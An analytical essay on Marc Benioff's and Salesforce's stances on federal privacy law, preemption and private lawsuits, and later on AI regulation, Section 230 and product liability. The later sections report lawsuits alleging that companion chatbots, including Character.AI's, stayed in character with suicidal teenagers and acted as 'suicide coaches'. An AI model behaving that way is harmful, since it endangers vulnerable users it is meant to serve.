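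Either version would benefit people in states with no privacy law. Californians might lose some of their existing rights under a federal ceiling, which would override stronger state protections, but not under a floor.

Benioff's remark about ZIP codes suggests a ceiling, meaning a federal law that states could not strengthen. If federal law set only a floor, privacy would still depend on a person's ZIP code, though less than before, and companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. A strict enough ceiling could satisfy most people at first, since nobody would lose by it. But it would cause trouble later, when a new abuse appeared and only Congress could deal with it.

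### California's ballot measure and the law that replaced it

In 2018 Benioff supported a California ballot measure that was the strictest state privacy proposal at the time. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had spent about $3 million on the measure, which would have let Californians learn what data a business held on them and forbid the business to sell it. They could also have sued over security breaches and other violations. According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, Google, Facebook, Amazon, AT&T and Comcast each gave about $200,000 to the campaign against it, although Facebook stopped contributing in April.

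On 28 June 2018 California's legislature unanimously passed a compromise bill, AB 375, and Mactaggart's group withdrew its ballot measure in return. TechTarget reported that Benioff had backed the measure and then the bill.

The compromise bill was weaker than the measure in most respects. It allowed companies to charge more to people who refused to have their data sold, gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation before facing a fine, and let individuals sue only over data breaches. But it added a right to deletion. Benioff had described this feature more vividly than any other on television, although the measure he had been supporting did not include it.

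Benioff worried about a patchwork of state privacy laws, but he supported California's, one of the first. His support makes sense as a way to build pressure for a federal law, because once California had acted, companies that would have been content with no privacy law had a strong reason to want a federal one.

### The Business Roundtable letter

On 10 September 2019, less than four months before the California law took effect, the Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives of large American companies, sent a letter to congressional leaders. The letter, signed by 51 of its members, asked for a national privacy law "as soon as possible". Keith Block, who had shared the chief executive's job with Benioff since 2018, signed for Salesforce. Benioff's own name is not on the letter, so it is better evidence of the company's position than of his. The heads of Amazon, AT&T and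 Comcast also signed, which put Salesforce on the same side as three companies that had paid to defeat the measure Benioff backed.

The letter is mild. It repeats the complaint about inconsistent state laws and leaves the details to an attached framework, which the legal blog Inside Privacy summarised. The framework includes rights to transparency, control, correction and deletion. It would also override state and local privacy laws and rule out a private right of action, so only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could sue a company under the law. A company that followed an approved code of conduct would be presumed to be complying.

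Joe Hoelscher, a Texas lawyer who deals with privacy in child welfare cases, said that banning private lawsuits would "gut" consumer protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *CEOs want a national privacy law*. He thought the executives wanted to override state laws because those laws held them to account. Tom Garrubba of Shared Assessments, a firm that assesses the risks of using outside vendors, welcomed the ban because it would prevent frivolous suits.

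Suppose the shopper lived in Ohio and the retailer ignored her request. An unwanted record costs her almost no money, so she would never sue alone. Private lawsuits matter mainly because lawyers can combine thousands of small claims like hers, which is also why companies fear them. Without such suits, she would need a public official to take up her complaint. Officials can hurt a company. EWSolutions' *State privacy law compliance* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that American states imposed about $3.4 billion in privacy fines in 2025. But officials have to choose which companies to pursue, and a retailer that ignores deletion requests is unlikely to be a priority. Hoelscher's "gut" is too strong, but he is right that people would lose something without private lawsuits. Europeans can bring them, so on this point the framework departed from the law Benioff had held up as a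 model.

### Salesforce's four requirements

Salesforce took a different line when it renewed its call for a federal law in 2021. Salesforce listed four things that such a law should contain:

- Clear duties for companies, including collecting no more data than they need, with separate duties for processors that match the GDPR's.
- Rights for individuals to see, correct, delete and obtain a copy of their data.
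- Transparency and control, with notices that appear at the moment a company is about to do something important with a person's data.
- Effective enforcement, by a strong central regulator and through "some form of individual redress" for people harmed by violations.

If "redress" means a right to sue, the last requirement conflicts with the 2019 framework's ban on private lawsuits. But it could also mean a complaint to a regulator with the power to order compensation, which the ban would not prevent. Salesforce wanted privacy protection that "would not vary by your zip code", so it still seemed to favour a federal law that states could not strengthen.

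Salesforce championed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which would have overridden most state privacy laws and, after a delay, given individuals a limited right to sue. This suggests that the company was at least willing to accept such lawsuits.

### Federal privacy bills since 2022

The 2022 bill got further than any other. A House committee sent it to the full House that July, but the House never voted on it. Hugh Gamble, a Salesforce lobbyist, said in the company's 2023 interview that Congress had turned to other priorities. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026) more convincingly attributes the bill's failure to disputes over preemption, consent and private lawsuits. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had objected that it did not guarantee the existing protections in her state, California.

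In April 2024 the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and the Republican chair of its House counterpart released a draft of a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. Salesforce applauded it. The draft offered much the same compromise, giving businesses a single national standard and consumers a right to sue. It became a House bill but never left committee.

House Republicans then introduced the SECURE Data Act on 22 April 2026. It closely resembles the laws that many states already have, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*. People could correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, and companies would need consent to use sensitive data. But the bill would override all state laws related to its provisions without giving consumers a private right of action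 in return, as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported.

Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, told the hearing in June that a ceiling would stop Maryland from banning the sale of its residents' sensitive data. He said Californians would also lose a system that lets them delete their data from all data brokers in one step. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, criticized the bill's limits on collection because a company could keep collecting whatever it liked as long as it disclosed the purpose in a privacy policy that few people read.

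Salesforce does not appear to have taken its own public position on the bill, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group to which it belongs, supports the bill. Kate Goodloe, a managing director at the group, praised the bill's separate duties for controllers and processors and argued that it goes beyond California's law in places, for example by requiring consent for sensitive data (Goodloe (2026), in *Testimony of Kate Goodloe*). She also said a federal law should be "worthy of preempting" state laws and should not weaken them. Judging by Pallone's examples, the bill does not meet that standard.

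The bill also falls short of what Salesforce asked for in 2021. It includes the individual rights and the processor duties, but only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it, and it provides no clear form of individual redress. A trade group with dozens of members does not speak for each of them on every clause, so Salesforce may well have reservations that it could state itself.

The bill is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reported in September that experts saw little chance of a law this year because of midterm elections and other business. Ted Claypoole, a privacy lawyer, told TechTarget in 2018 that a national law was improbable, and none has passed in the eight years since. He also said that after 10 or 15 years it would be too late, because businesses would have been built on using data.

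The patchwork of state laws Benioff warned about now exists. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counts 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws, up from 20 at the start of the year, after Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed theirs. The International Association of Privacy Professionals counts 23, according to LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*, because it leaves out Florida's narrower law. The laws are more alike than he feared. Goodloe testified that 21 of the 22 laws on her group's list share the same basic structure, with California the exception, although states have already amended their laws at least 29 times. She sees the amendments as a reason for one national standard, which Congress has yet to pass, but they are also evidence that states can repair their privacy laws.

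Massachusetts may be the next state to pass a data privacy law. In October, *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include* (Suresh, 2026) made the familiar argument that the state's legislators should let residents sue.

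## How the earlier arguments carried over to AI

Benioff asked for rules on AI in the same television interview in which he called for a privacy law. A week earlier, in May 2018, Google had demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings in a humanlike voice. Benioff thought nobody could tell Duplex from a person and said "we have to have better regulations and controls", according to Salesforce. He didn't say what the controls should do. The obvious control is a requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine, which New York now imposes on AI companions.

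By October 2019 he was grouping AI with social media, telling business journalists in New York that both needed much stronger controls, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Marc Benioff of Salesforce Sounds Alarm on Technology*. When the interviewer asked whether Salesforce itself enabled some of the trouble, he said companies "can't wash their hands of what people do with their products". He cited Salesforce's new office for ethical use and its decision to stop the sale of assault weapons through its e-commerce software. The principle is good, but it is hard to reconcile with the Backpage cases, in which Salesforce's lawyers were claiming immunity that same month.

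In September 2023 Salesforce and seven other companies signed voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. Four months later, on a Davos panel with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Benioff said that social media had gone very badly over the previous decade and that the AI industry needed a healthy partnership with regulators to avoid a repeat.

### His statements in 2026

On 14 January 2026 Benioff told the talk show TBPN about a *60 Minutes* report on Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Several families had sued the company over harm to their children. He called what he saw "the worst thing I've ever seen in my life", according to Briefly's *Marc Benioff says a documentary about Character.AI's effects on children*. As a remedy, he proposed reforming Section 230, according to a summary by TBPN Digest (2026).

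Six days later, at Davos, Benioff told CNBC that AI models had become "suicide coaches" and that the early, unregulated years of social media were playing out again, Quartz (2026) reported. He repeated most of his older arguments on a panel that day, according to the transcript, Digital Watch's *Where Can New Growth Come From?* (2026). He wanted Section 230 "reshaped" because technology companies would otherwise escape responsibility for the damage they do to families. He said media companies, including his own *Time*, have to answer for their work. He also cited the governments that had set a minimum age for social media as a lesson for AI.

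On the panel, Benioff said "reshaped", which is milder than "abolish", the word he used in 2019. *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector* (Angelo, 2026) still described him as fighting for repeal, which goes further than his remarks on the panel.

In 2018 Benioff complained that technology companies did not understand how people were abusing their products. He now made a stronger version of that argument, saying that most computer scientists do not fully understand how AI models themselves operate. Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed on the panel that the most vulnerable need the protection of regulation, but she worried that people would turn away from AI without seeing what it could do in areas such as cancer detection.

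Enterprise AI World's *Calls for AI Regulation are Heard at the World Economic Forum* cites a database of at least 12 deaths between March 2023 and November 2025 in which conversations with a chatbot played a role, and OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Neither number measures how often a chatbot makes things worse. The second mostly reflects how many people in distress talk to one, so even a small change in how it answers them could matter a lot. The word "coaches" also reflects the families' side of the story, since Character.AI denied wrongdoing and settled before trial.

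In July Benioff said AI must not become "Social Media 2.0". That month he and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda became co-chairs of the AI for Good Global Commission, convened by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology. The *Strategic Overview* lists policy on social media platforms among the experience the commission will draw on. The commission says one of its focus areas is the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" in AI development. It issues non-binding calls to action.

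The commission's more than 40 founding members include executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives". That is fair, though the members also include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and several African ministers. After the first meeting, ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reported that members had called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI. That call is so general that almost any company could probably comply with it.

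By September, at Dreamforce, Benioff had largely stopped asking for new rules. In an interview with Fortune (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*), he dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but said companies must answer for what they make "before people are hurt". He named product liability as a legal route, comparing AI companies to carmakers whose vehicles malfunction. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies.

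Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* that Benioff's guests at the conference disagreed more openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development and wanted the industry to examine its own safety record and set common standards. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the industry needed no new laws or regulations and should run as fast as it could.

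When a reporter asked Benioff about Huang's view, he said it was "a very fluid moment" and that "we already have regulations around the models", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). He didn't name the regulations. Eight months earlier, he had been comparing AI to social media before regulation.

LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) concluded that Benioff, Altman and Huang all prefer self-regulation to any legal constraint. This slightly overstates Benioff's position, because he supports the threat of lawsuits, which is a legal constraint.

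### Why Section 230 may not protect a chatbot

At Davos, Benioff said that when a chatbot coaches a child into suicide, its maker is "not responsible because of Section 230". He was probably wrong, because the law covers information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information.

If a patient asks a chatbot about the same dentist and it generates the false claim that she was convicted of fraud, no other person wrote that claim, and the company whose model produced it is at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI.

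AI companies could counter that a model only rearranges what others have provided, since it learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. That argument might work for a chatbot that accurately quotes a newspaper, but it seems much weaker for one that talks with a lonely teenager for months.

The courts have not settled the question. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, and Google because of its ties to the company, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let a product liability claim proceed. Character.AI had relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, but Conway was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with five families, according to Briefly's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff calls out AI models as 'suicide coaches'*.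 The ruling therefore never reached an appeals court.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, alleging negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences. Benioff therefore had some reason to worry, since a family must spend time and money fighting even a weak defence until a higher court rejects it. But a short amendment would deal with this, such as the one Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, which would have withdrawn the law's protection from claims about generative AI. Full repeal would mostly affect companies that host other people's posts.

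Hosting still matters for some AI harms. Angelo suggests that Section 230 could shield companies from liability for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. I think whether it does depends on the company.

If someone makes a fake picture of the dentist with one company's image generator and posts it on Facebook, Facebook has its usual protection, but the generator's maker has a weak claim to any.

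Benioff's comparison with *Time* fits AI better than it fit Facebook. *Time* is responsible for text that its own staff produce, and a chatbot's text similarly comes from the company's own product, although no editor reads it before the user does.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Product liability suits this situation because it doesn't require a human author who chose the words. The rules vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to show four things:

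- The chatbot is a product, and the defendant supplies it as a business.
- It was defective when it reached the user, because of a manufacturing fault, a bad design or a missing warning.
- The defect caused the injury.
- The injury is of a kind the law compensates, which usually means harm to a person or to property and not just lost money.

Under the classic rule, she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But for bad designs, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful.

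Showing that a safer design was possible can be fairly simple with a car. If the brakes fail, an engineer might find a leaking seal and show that a better one would have cost five dollars. But suppose a 14-year-old tells a companion chatbot for months that he does not want to live, and it stays in character. His parents' lawyers would propose other designs, such as real age checks or a chatbot that drops the character and directs him to a crisis line. The company would reply that these measures would also interrupt novelists and people whom the conversation was helping. A jury would have to weigh the two arguments.

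Causation is probably the hardest part, because a teenager in that state often has other troubles and the company will point to them. But the family has one advantage over people who sue social media companies, because the chat log records everything the product told him.

The first item on the list is also in dispute. American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. Two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1991. Conway made a similar distinction, allowing the claim only where it concerned defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. That distinction is easier to apply to autoplay than to a chatbot, because fixing a chatbot usually means changing what it says.

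Legislators could settle who is liable for harm caused by AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over them. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union has gone furthest. Its directive counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

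### Can liability work "before people are hurt"?

Benioff wanted to hold companies responsible before people are hurt, but people can bring a product liability suit only after harm has occurred. Setzer died in February 2024, and the settlement came almost two years later.

The standard reply is that liability deters harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent injuries for which juries would award $50 million. A company that expects to pay those awards will install the safeguard in advance, without an official having to propose it. This also fits Benioff's remark to Herrera that only the companies know what is going on in their labs, because liability leaves the decision to the people who have the information.

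Liability works only if the company expects to pay. If one victim in five sues and wins, the expected bill falls to $10 million and the safeguard is no longer worth its cost to the company. Punitive damages can close some of that gap. But a start-up with little money could do more harm than it can pay for, and no lawsuit can compensate anyone for a catastrophe on the scale that Benioff dismissed. His choice of remedy makes more sense if he is right about that risk.

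Cars are also an awkward example for him, because American carmakers face lawsuits but must also meet federal safety standards before they sell a car. Those standards have required seat belts since 1968. Some states have begun to treat chatbots the same way. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis hotlines, Enterprise AI World reports. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires similar precautions and lets injured users sue. These laws come much closer to regulating "before people are hurt" than product liability alone does. If only the companies know what happens in their labs, that is also a reason to make them disclose it.

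Benioff was already emphasizing company responsibility in 2019, when he said there were steps business could take "as governments fiddle", according to BuzzFeed News. But that same month he also complained that government was doing "too little too late" and repeated his call for a privacy law, according to Salesforce (2019). In September 2026, however, he put most of the responsibility on the companies and would not say whether government should do anything more.

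Benioff told Herrera that companies should rank their values so that they know which comes first when two conflict. He also proposed a list like the Fortune 500 that would rank companies by their ethics. Such a list might embarrass a few companies, but it would have little effect on a company whose users never see it, and its compilers would have as much trouble as everyone else finding out what happens inside AI labs.

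### Salesforce's interests in AI

Salesforce now sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a business, under the name Agentforce. Morgan's *Why Did Marc Benioff Call LLMs ‘Suicide Coaches’?* noted that Salesforce was pushing these agents aggressively when Benioff gave his January warnings, while also reducing how much they could do on their own. Slackbot, the assistant in Salesforce's workplace chat service, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Salesforce announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2025, according to Audacy's *Salesforce CEO calls for AI regulation to prevent suicides*.

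*AI progress and responsibility* (Albertson, 2026) reported that Salesforce extended its work with Claude at Dreamforce and launched Koa, a model for CRM data built on Nvidia's Nemotron. Benioff was therefore interviewing the heads of three of his business partners. Salesforce's venture arm has also been an investor in Anthropic since 2023.

These ties give him a reason to avoid calling for strict rules on AI developers, though they don't prove that this is why he was so guarded in September. He had most of the same partners in January, when he was much blunter. But he singled out Character.AI then, although OpenAI was facing a similar suit.

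Product liability would also cost Salesforce less than it would cost a maker of consumer chatbots. If a Salesforce agent gives a retailer's customer the wrong refund, the loss is only financial, and such losses are usually governed by contracts and mostly fall outside product liability. A companion chatbot for teenagers, by contrast, can contribute to a death. Salesforce could still be liable, because a seller can be responsible for a finished product even when a supplier made the faulty part, and Salesforce's agents may one day do work in which mistakes injure people. For now, though, the remedy Benioff prefers would fall mainly on other companies, as the privacy law would have. Salesforce has invested in some of those companies, so it would still bear some of the cost.

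Others have taken up his old argument against a patchwork of state laws. President Trump said in December 2025 that there must be "only one rulebook" for AI and warned against 50 different sets of rules, and OpenAI has complained that differing state laws are a burden, according to Quartz. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In 2018, Benioff argued for replacing state privacy laws with a national one. Removing state AI laws before Congress writes a replacement would leave less protection for the children he talked about at Davos. Salesforce does not appear to have taken a public position on Trump's order or on the AI LEAD Act.
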